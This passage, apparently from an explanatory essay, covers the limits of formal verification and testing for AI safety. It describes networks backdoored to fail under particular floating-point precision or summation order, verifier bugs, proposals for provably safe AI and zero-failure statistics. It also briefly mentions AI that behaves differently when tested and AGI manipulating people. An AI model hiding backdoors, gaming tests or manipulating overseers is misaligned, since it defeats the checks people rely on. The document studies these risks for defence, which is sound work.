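In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity turned this discrepancy into a test for verifiers. They started with a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a backdoor, a hidden part that makes the network give wrong answers. The backdoor is triggered by a property of the computer, not by anything in the picture. One version checks the precision by calculating a sum like the one above. The network labelled 98.11% of the test pictures correctly when the backdoor was inactive and 0.11% when it was active.

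Other versions detect the order in which the computer adds numbers. The order doesn't matter in exact arithmetic, but it can change a floating-point sum. Suppose the numbers are 512 ones, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴. In single precision, adding them in that order gives 512. If the computer starts with 2²⁴ and then adds the ones one at a time, each 1 is lost to rounding, and subtracting 2²⁴ at the end gives 0. Programs that run on many processors at once often reorder their sums to save time, and sometimes the order varies from run to run.

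Szász and colleagues built five backdoored networks, two of them sensitive to precision and three to order. They tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, making ten set-ups. They ran each set-up on one precision test and all three ordering tests. A set-up passed a test if it certified none of the first 100 pictures.

| Test | Set-ups that passed |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0 of 10 |
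| Order, easiest | 10 of 10 |
| Order, intermediate | 4 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 10 |

They attribute the four passes on the intermediate test to luck, since nothing in those verifiers ensures that they consider every possible order.

The precision result seems the most worrying. Nine of the ten set-ups ran in double precision, but the main machine-learning libraries use single precision by default, so a mismatch between verifier and network must be common. The hardest ordering test is less realistic, because its backdoor stayed inactive in all eight computing environments that Szász and colleagues tried. They argue that verifiers should detect it anyway, because listing every order that a complicated system might use is very hard.

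With the easiest backdoor, a network running in PyTorch on a graphics processor got 0.11% of the pictures right when it received them one at a time and 98.11% when it received them ten at a time. An engineer who changed the number of pictures sent at once would have no reason to think that a proof depended on it.

None of this refutes the mathematics behind the verifiers. Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed one, and the verifiers were designed for the former. Papers and manuals rarely make the distinction as clearly. For example, in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers of the verifier PyRAT write that it maintains "floating-point soundness". That could mean that PyRAT accounts for its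 own rounding, or that it accounts for rounding in the deployed network as well. (PyRAT was not one of the eight verifiers in the experiment.)

It is harder to judge how many published proofs rounding invalidates. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, the discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of them. Murray found no false certificates at normal radii for normally trained networks, but that certifier's loose bounds leave a safety margin. A complete verifier has no such margin, so it can certify pictures that only just qualify, and a tiny rounding error can make those certificates false. Published figures for certified accuracy are probably close to correct, since few pictures are likely to be that close to the limit unless somebody has tampered with the network.

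### Ordinary bugs in verifiers

Verifiers can also return false proofs because a programmer made a mistake. These bugs are hard to notice. If a verifier reports that a property holds, and neither an attack nor another verifier can find a counterexample, nobody knows whether the report is true.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, avoid this problem by planting counterexamples. They trained small networks to misclassify chosen inputs by a narrow margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. They ran much stronger attacks and kept only the planted inputs that these attacks failed to find, which left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks. A verifier must be wrong if it certifies a network as robust in a region that contains one of these counterexamples.

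Three well-established verifiers returned false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so for two networks that use average pooling, which replaces small windows of a picture with their averages. In one configuration, each certified all ten counterexamples planted in these two networks. The 2023 version of Marabou certified 29 of the 30 planted in three other networks.

The developers traced the first two failures to auto_LiRPA, a library that both verifiers use to compute bounds. Its code was written as if a pooling window always moved by exactly its own width, so it silently computed wrong bounds when the window moved by a different amount. The developers have since fixed it. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their program communicates with a commercial optimiser, but the cause remains unknown.

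The shared library matters because researchers often check verifiers against each other. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same bug, so when both certify a network, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be.

On most of the networks, no verifier returned a false proof. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou returned none on any network, although neither could handle the two transformer networks. One of the researchers behind SoundnessBench co-leads the team that develops α,β-CROWN, so they had found a serious bug in their own tool.

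### What the competition's error counts mean

The yearly verification competition provides more data. In the 2026 edition, Ladner and colleagues list eight of the 13 tools under the heading "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample:

| Tool | Entries under this heading | Problems solved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
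| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

The totals do not separate false proofs from other entries, so the eight verifiers did not necessarily all return false proofs. A tool can get an entry for reporting that a property holds when there is a counterexample, which is a false proof. It can also get one for reporting that a property is violated without supplying a valid counterexample, even if the property really is violated. Only a false proof would mislead someone who relies on the verifier for safety.

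Readers can sometimes infer from the detailed scores why a tool was penalised. On safeNLP, a set of 1,080 problems about text classifiers, two tools solved every problem and found that 418 properties hold and 662 are violated. Agate, which its developer describes as an early implementation, proved 162 of the 418 and received 661 penalties. If these were all for false proofs, Agate would have claimed to prove nearly every violated property but well under half of the true ones. More likely, it detected the violations but failed to supply acceptable counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on the same problems and got credit for 573 violations. These add up to 659, just short of the 662 violated properties, so a similar explanation is plausible.

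Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to break a problem's limits slightly, to make up for rounding, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it. The 2026 rules therefore required the input to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers ran the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output missed the requirement by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received full points, but the organisers did not use its answer to penalise tools that had claimed a proof. They acknowledge that borderline cases could give different results in another environment.

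The list can also miss false proofs. The organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance, so a false proof goes unpenalised if no tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, Marabou reported that it had verified every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network. No other tool could refute its results, but they later turned out to be unsound. In 2026, ACT reported proofs of all 200 problems in that year's vision transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123. ACT's proofs may well be correct, but the competition has no way to confirm the ones that no other tool could reproduce.

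Some newer benchmarks address this problem. One consists of logical formulas with known answers, which the organisers translate into networks, and another uses planted counterexamples like those in SoundnessBench. On the logical formulas, CORA proved all 50 true properties, found 49 of the 50 violations and received its only penalty. The penalty must therefore have been for the remaining violated property, though the scores don't show whether CORA claimed a proof or submitted a bad counterexample.

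Vibecheck, one of the five tools with no entries, came second overall with 3,108 correct answers. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that they had an AI model write the program. α,β-CROWN had a single entry in more than 3,000 answers. These two records suggest that the best verifiers now make few detectable mistakes on problems of this kind.

### Remedies and what they leave out

The most direct remedy for rounding errors is to include them in the proof. Murray keeps the usual Lipschitz bound for the exact network and adds a second bound on how far rounding can shift the output for any input within the radius. The certifier accepts a picture only if the winning class's lead exceeds the combined shift allowed by the two bounds. It rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false, and it takes only milliseconds per picture.

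The stricter check certifies fewer images, but the loss was small for every network except the one trained on CIFAR-10. Murray recovered most of that loss by measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment. This is a good result, because accounting for rounding can easily make a verifier useless. For example, part of ERAN, an older verifier that also covers floating-point networks, could certify almost nothing on four of five image networks in single precision.

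Murray's theorem applies only if the network consists of fully connected layers, the hardware follows the standard rounding rules, and the activation functions (the simple functions that neurons apply to their inputs) introduce no rounding. The last condition excludes some popular activation functions, such as the sigmoid.

Murray's work also still has a trusted base. Murray developed the theory with generative AI and verified it with the proof checker Rocq. Because Rocq checks every step, Murray could concentrate on auditing the definitions, axioms and main theorems, which a proof checker cannot compare with reality. But the certifier in the experiments is a separate Python program, also written with AI, that no proof covers, as Murray clearly states. Describing the program itself as formally verified would be the same mistake as citing SafeOpt's theorem for a version with a different constant.

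Another approach is to use tools for ordinary software to check, line by line, the program that runs the network. These tools work with the actual floating-point operations and can detect faults that do not appear in exact arithmetic. For example, the SoftSign function, x / (|x| + 1), mathematically never decreases as x increases, but in single precision it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for x slightly above 15. A proof that relies on the function never decreasing therefore does not apply to the program.

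Tools for verifying neural-network code are not yet reliable. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues ran eight of them on 912 pieces of code with known answers. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11%, the wrong answer for 3%, and no conclusion for the rest, so more than a fifth of their definite answers were wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, while specialised network verifiers can check some properties of networks with over a million neurons.

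Software verifiers also have to rely on assumptions about how mathematical functions such as the hyperbolic tangent behave, because the C standard leaves the details to each library. When Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for these functions, the results improved only slightly. They also found that most of the tools had improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after the release of an earlier version of the tests, so the current scores may soon be out of date.

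Researchers can also try to remove the verifier from the trusted base, for example by proving its code correct, as Tobler and colleagues did for their certifier. That is feasible for a short program but would be much harder for a large verifier that depends on graphics processors and commercial software.

The alternative is to have the verifier write a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. Then a bug in the verifier does little harm, because the checker rejects the faulty proof. At present, competitors must supply a counterexample that anyone can test when they report a violation, but they supply no evidence when they report that a property holds. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing methods produce proofs only for particular verifiers, so these methods cannot be used to test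 most of the others.

A checkable proof would probably have exposed the pooling bug, if the checker's description of pooling was right. It would not solve the rounding problem unless it described the deployed network's arithmetic. Szász and colleagues think describing that arithmetic will require strong assumptions, ideally that the computer always adds in the same known order, with known precision and rounding. An engineer could then repeat the deployed network's calculation exactly, but would have to verify the network again after changing the library, the processor or even the number of pictures it receives at a time.

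## Proposals to prove whole AI systems safe

An engineer can write down exactly how a computer adds numbers. Some researchers want proofs to cover much more, including what a powerful AI system does to the people and things around it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general framework. Its 17 co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in very capable systems, partly because a system might detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

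### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The framework has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

Suppose an AI operates the gates of a dam. The world model might describe how the water level responds to the gates and to any rainfall up to 200 millimetres a day. The specification might limit the chance of an overflow to one in a million per year. Before moving a gate, the AI has to supply a plan and a proof that the plan meets the specification. The verifier checks the proof and blocks the plan if it finds a mistake.

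This applies the kind of safety filter that robots use to a much larger part of the world. The verifier doesn't need to know how the AI came up with the plan, so the AI can be a huge neural network that nobody understands. But if 300 millimetres of rain falls in a day, the dam may overflow even though every proof was correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

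| Component | Level 0 | An intermediate level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

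"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" states that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, unlike at level 6, someone who stops the search after a month knows how much remains uncovered. The paper's definition of a guaranteed safe system is looser, because it also accepts an "asymptotic guarantee", which holds only as computation approaches infinity. A system could therefore seemingly qualify as "guaranteed safe" without a guarantee that holds after any finite amount of computation.

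A high grade for one component doesn't make up for a low grade for another. A level 1 world model, for example, is a trained simulator whose workings nobody understands, so even a perfect proof would only establish what happens in the simulator.

### "The only path to controllable AGI"

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already made a bolder proposal in *Provably safe systems* for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They want AI to write software that carries a proof of its own compliance, and hardware that runs only such software. Drones, chip factories and DNA synthesis machines would also act only after receiving proofs of safety.

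Tegmark and Omohundro's subtitle calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". Their abstract makes the weaker claim that this is the only path that "guarantees" safe, controlled AGI, and by the end of the paper they write only that it "may be" the only guaranteed solution. The abstract's claim is close to a truism if a guarantee means a mathematical proof, but the subtitle's requires an argument that people could never control AGI by any other means.

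Both also co-wrote the 2024 paper, whose wording varies in a similar way. In the abstract, Dalrymple and colleagues promise an argument for "the necessity of this approach", but in the discussion they concede that it "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees. Researchers might, for example, extract an understandable set of rules from a network and prove things about those rules directly. Dalrymple and colleagues end by recommending a portfolio of methods, including tests.

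Tegmark and Omohundro base their case on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, they conclude that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may find a way to do so.

Any true property of an isolated computer can be proved in principle, because one could check every state that the machine can reach. But the number of possible states of a single kilobyte of memory is 2,467 digits long, so a proof can exist without anyone ever finding it. The lack of a known proof is therefore much weaker evidence of a flaw than the argument suggests.

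The larger difficulty is that safety concerns people, who are not part of the computer's state. To prove anything about them, we need axioms that describe the world, and the proof rules out only those attacks that are impossible under the axioms. In Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI*, the goal is to make harm impossible "according to the laws of physics". Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs for those systems relied on models that ruled out attacks the laws of physics allow.

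### Can the world model be good enough?

The software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains a popular testing tool and supports formal verification as one method among several. But in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds complains that many papers on formal verification "substantially over-claim".

One of the talk's objections is that the networks inside modern AI systems are far too large to verify. This is a good objection to verifying the network, but the dam's verifier checks only plans. Tegmark and Omohundro avoid the problem differently, by replacing powerful networks with ordinary software that AI writes. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such software could compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

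The objection to the world model is harder to answer. Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework only moves the problem to the world model, since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

Defenders reply that the model can be crude, as in a robot's safety filter, as long as it includes everything that could happen. A household robot's model, for example, could allow people to walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, as a set of possibilities without probabilities.

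This works well for collisions but not for conversation. If the model allows a person to react to a sentence in any way, every sentence could lead to harm and the verifier must block them all. To approve any sentence, the verifier needs an assumption about how people respond to what they read. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable.

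Another reply is that the guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. If this chance is at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The formula is sound, but a system that acts once a minute would need an ε of about one in 52 million for 99% confidence over a year. It is also unclear how to obtain a trustworthy ε, especially if the AI keeps creating situations that nobody has seen before.

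Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that might happen. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in a network that people cannot audit.

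The most persuasive reply from supporters of these proposals is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. If a dam's model stops at 200 millimetres of rain, a regulator can ask why, but would struggle to find the equivalent assumption in a set of test results. This is a good reason to build world models, but it doesn't justify calling the result a guarantee without mentioning the model.

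Engineers can also add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup system if the two diverge. They can make the proof easier by having it cover only a short period, after which the system must obtain a new proof or shut down safely. Both measures seem sensible for a dam, where the water rises over hours. They offer less protection against a harm that nobody can reverse once it has begun, such as the release of a virus.

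### Defining harm, and the DNA example

Writing the specification is a separate problem. Dalrymple and colleagues ask how one would formalise the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. An easily measured substitute may match our judgement in ordinary situations but stop matching it once a capable system optimises for the substitute.

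Under one general definition, an AI causes harm only if it makes a bad outcome more likely than it would have been had the AI done nothing. By that standard, a robot lifeguard that watches a swimmer drown has caused no harm. Any general definition involves a choice about what to count as harm, and a proof cannot show whether that choice was right.

In narrower settings, engineers can often avoid the general question. For example, they can specify that a car must keep a certain distance from any object without defining what it means for its camera to recognise a pedestrian correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying the whole system's safety this way, and their approach is probably the best answer to the objection where it applies.

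DNA synthesis is the most disputed example. Tegmark and Omohundro write that an AI for biochemical design would not synthesise anything unless it was "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds replies that this is like asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar AI, which would verify that the risk from a given sequence is below a cautious limit. But they acknowledge in a footnote that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

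Defenders have offered two narrower versions:

- **An approved list.** A safety board lists the permitted sequences, and engineers prove that the machine cannot make any others. This seems achievable and would be useful. But the proof shows only that a sequence is on the list, and the claim that it is safe for humans still rests on the board's judgement. Researchers who want to make something new would have to wait for the board.
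- **A cautious test for infection.** A virus has to get into human cells to infect someone. The verifier could compare each of its proteins with the proteins on the surface of those cells and reject anything that might let it in. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but it avoids having to simulate an entire human body. It requires reliable predictions of how proteins interact, and it does not cover toxic chemicals, which Dalrymple and colleagues include in their specification.

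Both versions are more realistic than the original wording because they prove a different, weaker property. It is useful to know that a machine makes only listed sequences, but a customer who hears "provably safe for humans" would expect far more.

### Feasible for narrow systems, important for general ones

The same shift occurs in the wider debate. Advocates usually argue that guarantees are necessary by describing AI that is more intelligent than people and acts in the open world, then argue that guarantees are feasible by citing aircraft controllers, login systems and chips that work only in a permitted location. Each half of the argument may be sound, but the examples don't show that anyone could obtain a guarantee for the systems that supposedly make it necessary.

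In a demonstration in Tegmark's talk, a small network learns to add binary numbers, another program turns what it has learned into Python code, and a verifier proves that the code adds any two numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and it does show that the steps can work together. Tegmark also recommends making AGI illegal unless it comes with quantitative safety bounds, but AGI lacks the exact and uncontroversial specification that addition has.

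The best argument for these proposals is that narrow guarantees can still protect people from general AI. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that an AGI's computations are dangerous only if they lead to harmful actions, so we could secure the laboratories, weapons and power grids that an AGI might attack. Dalrymple and colleagues add that verified sensors or remote kill switches would be worth having even if the most ambitious proposals fail.

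This programme is reasonable, but it guarantees only that certain equipment resists certain attacks, not that the AI is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves expect AGI to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and a proof about equipment doesn't rule out manipulation of the people who have access to it.

Restricting AI to answering questions wouldn't remove the problem. Hatfield-Dodds notes that a user can ask the AI which action to take next, carry it out automatically and repeat.

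### What the ARIA programme has delivered

A British government agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has funded work on the framework since 2024 through a £59 million programme that Dalrymple originally led. According to the programme's revised plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its proofs.

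In April 2025, nine teams were to develop quantitative safety guarantees for AI in such fields, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). That November, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper system. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI was improving faster than expected, so many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway.

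ARIA later also dropped the planned second phase of applications to physical systems. According to its web page *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper cannot restrain a model that anyone can download and run without the gatekeeper. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now focuses on tools for proof and on cybersecurity.

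As of early December 2026, the page reports no finished system with the kind of guarantee ARIA first planned. The results it describes are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list includes 22 theoretical projects, which together are meant to define the languages in which people and AI systems could write world models and specifications.

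The programme's central claim, that people can put a powerful AI to work in the physical world under a meaningful guarantee, has not yet been demonstrated. It would be unfair to call the programme a failure, though, because it runs until the end of 2027 and its cybersecurity projects, now eight with £22 million between them, were not due to begin until September 2026. ARIA's reasons for changing course also had little to do with whether the guarantees were possible.

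The new projects make a more modest claim. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), warns that a specification may be incomplete, that the list of possible attacks may omit real ones, and that the trusted base may contain false assumptions. ARIA therefore planned to pay an independent team to attack each system every eight weeks. The call also excludes attacks that rely on deceiving staff, compromising suppliers or exploiting physical side effects of the hardware. ARIA cites an estimate that attacks that don't involve deception or suppliers account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

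The American military research programme HACMS is a good precedent for work of this kind. Between 2012 and 2017, it built formally verified flight-control software, including for a helicopter that carries people, and expert attackers could not break it.

### What cheaper proofs change

Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon transform theorem proving, and they were right. The seL4 team needed about 27 person-years to verify 9,300 lines of code. In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, general-purpose AI models had to write programs that met 12,504 specifications and prove that they did. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one verification language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. Current models can probably do considerably better.

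A short program can check a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. This removes one of the main practical objections to the framework, that proofs about large systems would take too much expert labour.

However, the models in that benchmark received ready-made specifications. Ammann gives another example in the open letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026). A team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a very widely used compression library, and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This property is important, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. Guaranteeing that the files get smaller requires another theorem, which someone has to think to ask for.

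Even if an AI could instantly prove any true theorem, the dam's operators would still have to choose the rainfall limit and the acceptable risk of an overflow, and the biologists still could not state the theorem that a new DNA sequence is safe for humans. In mathematics, people usually agree on what a conjecture means before anyone proves it. AI's success there is therefore strong evidence that proofs will become easy to produce, but weak evidence about whether anyone can write the right specification for a chatbot.

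Proofs that are easy to produce do help indirectly with the other components, because they make it practical to reason about larger and more detailed models and to verify software that developers previously had to trust. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to suggest specifications and to find situations in which two candidate specifications disagree, though people would still have to decide which one they meant.

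Ammann accepts that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and expects these to become the main things people have to trust as AI takes over the search for proofs. Part of the programme's money goes to tools that help people inspect specifications and assumptions. A small team may have to review the specifications of far more software than it could have verified by hand.

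## What follows when tests find no failure

Nobody can yet state chatbot safety as a theorem, so the evidence for it comes mostly from tests. Developers send a model many prompts, grade the answers and count the failures. A count of zero limits how often the model can be failing, but less tightly than most people would guess.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share p of all requests. It handles one randomly chosen request without failing with probability 1 − p, and n independent requests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. By the usual convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out therefore satisfies

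(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which the statistician James Hanley set out for doctors in 1983. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, repeated it for surgeons, some of whom claimed that their keyhole operations had no deaths or complications. In the published series that Eypasch examined, no patient lost a limb or died because of an injury to a major blood vessel. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in the most reassuring series and 12 in 100 in the least reassuring.

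The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot:

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

If a developer finds no failures in 1,000 test prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%, so the developer can't rule out 30,000 failures in the next 10 million requests. A single failure in those tests would have raised the limit only to about 0.47%.

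The 0.3% figure is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so the true rate may be far lower, or even zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using such limits to compare risks or to combine them, because the pessimism accumulates. Suppose two separate components of a chatbot each pass 1,000 tests. Adding their limits gives 0.6%, but the correct limit on the sum of their failure rates is still 0.3%. If the rates added up to 0.6%, both components would pass every test only about once in 400 times.

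*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* goes further and recommends using everything already known about the risk, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". This is good advice for someone making a decision. If ten similar models each failed on about one request in 100,000, 0.3% is far too high a guess for the eleventh. But a reader may not share the developer's view of which models are similar, so a paper that relies on such knowledge should report the test result separately.

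### Conditions that test prompts often break

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases that will arise in use.

Prompts written from the same template are not independent. Suppose a tester writes 20 templates and fills each with 50 different names and places to get 1,000 prompts. If the model treats all the prompts from one template alike, the tester has effectively run only 20 tests. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 14% rather than 0.3%, and even that assumes the 20 templates are a fair sample of what people ask.

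Tests drawn from a different distribution than actual use can leave some users out entirely. If all 1,000 prompts are in English and a fifth of the users write in other languages, the tests put no limit on the failure rate for that fifth. For ordinary programs, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability measured in one environment into a figure for another.

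An adversary violates the second condition. Suppose one request in a billion makes a model fail. Ordinary users would hardly ever send it, and any practical number of random tests would almost certainly miss it. But someone who discovers that request can send it every time and get a failure rate of 100%.

If a tester finds three failures and the developer retrains the model until all 1,000 prompts pass, those prompts are no longer a random sample, because the developer adjusted the model to them. The tester needs new prompts to apply the rule of three to the repaired model. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one.

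The grader, which may be a person or another model, can also miss failures. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.6%.

### The precedent of aircraft software

Engineers faced these limits long before chatbots. A common requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

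In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out what it would take to check by testing that a system's probability of failure on a ten-hour mission is at most one in a billion. If a system only just met this requirement, a tester running one copy continuously would wait over a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

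Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what an observer with no prior knowledge should conclude after a program has run for some time without failing. In their model, the observer should give even odds that the program will run for as long again before it fails. The observer must therefore see a billion hours without a failure before giving even odds of another billion.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the common ones appear first and the rest are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

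Engineers also tried redundancy. If three teams write separate versions of a program and the computer takes a majority vote, the system gives a wrong answer only when at least two versions fail together. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, the vote fails about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. One plausible reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so different teams make mistakes on the same ones.

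Testing can't establish independence at these levels either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours, about a thousand times as often as if they were independent. A tester who ran the system for a century would probably never see a joint failure.

AI developers often put several safeguards in a row, such as a model that refuses harmful requests and a filter that checks its answers. If each misses one harmful request in 1,000, the share that gets past both could be anything up to one in 1,000, depending on how often the requests that fool the model also fool the filter. Multiplying the two rates to claim that only one in a million gets through assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Only tests of the two together can show the actual rate.

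In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier work and found its basic message still valid. Faster computers allowed far more simulated testing, but this shifted the doubt to other things, such as whether the program that judges the results is correct. Testing chatbots raises much the same problem. A developer can run millions of prompts, but usually can't have experts read millions of answers.

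Littlewood and Strigini also objected to two uses of their work. Some people had cited them for a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show, which they never gave. Others had argued that regulators were right to certify aircraft software without demonstrating a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, because nobody can demonstrate that. Littlewood and Strigini preferred to admit that confidence is limited and let society decide whether the risk is acceptable.

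### What 271 million driverless miles show

Driverless cars illustrate the rule of three well because their record is large and public. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far these cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans were then dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet needs about 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles without a death, to show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher. They calculated that 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

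This is the minimum because it assumes no deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require the fleet to drive until about 96 people had died, which would take some 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. RAND's test requires 275 million miles without a death, and Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks incidents for attorneys and others, reports that a driverless Waymo was part of a fatal collision in San Francisco in January 2025. Waymo's analysis counts crashes regardless of fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and the upper limit on the death rate after 271.3 million miles is about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate.

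The human figure is also a poor match for Waymo's data, because it covers the whole country, including motorways and motorcycles, while Waymo's data cover ordinary streets in five metropolitan areas. The blog Driverless Future argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes, not deaths, which would raise the minimum distance to 291 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

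The record on injuries is much stronger because injuries are common enough to count. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the published reduction of 95%, or 55 crashes, implies that Waymo's cars had about three where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small number, but even if it reflected unusually good luck and the long-run average were nearer nine, the rate would still be about 85% below the human one.

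| Claim | Does the mileage support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets | Yes | 82% fewer, over a large number of crashes |
| Fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths | Yes | About 3 against 58 |
| Fewer deaths | Not yet | Too few miles |
| Safer on motorways or in snow | No | The analysis leaves out motorways, and the cities get little snow |
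| The newest software is as safe as the record suggests | Only indirectly | The figures combine all versions since the service began |
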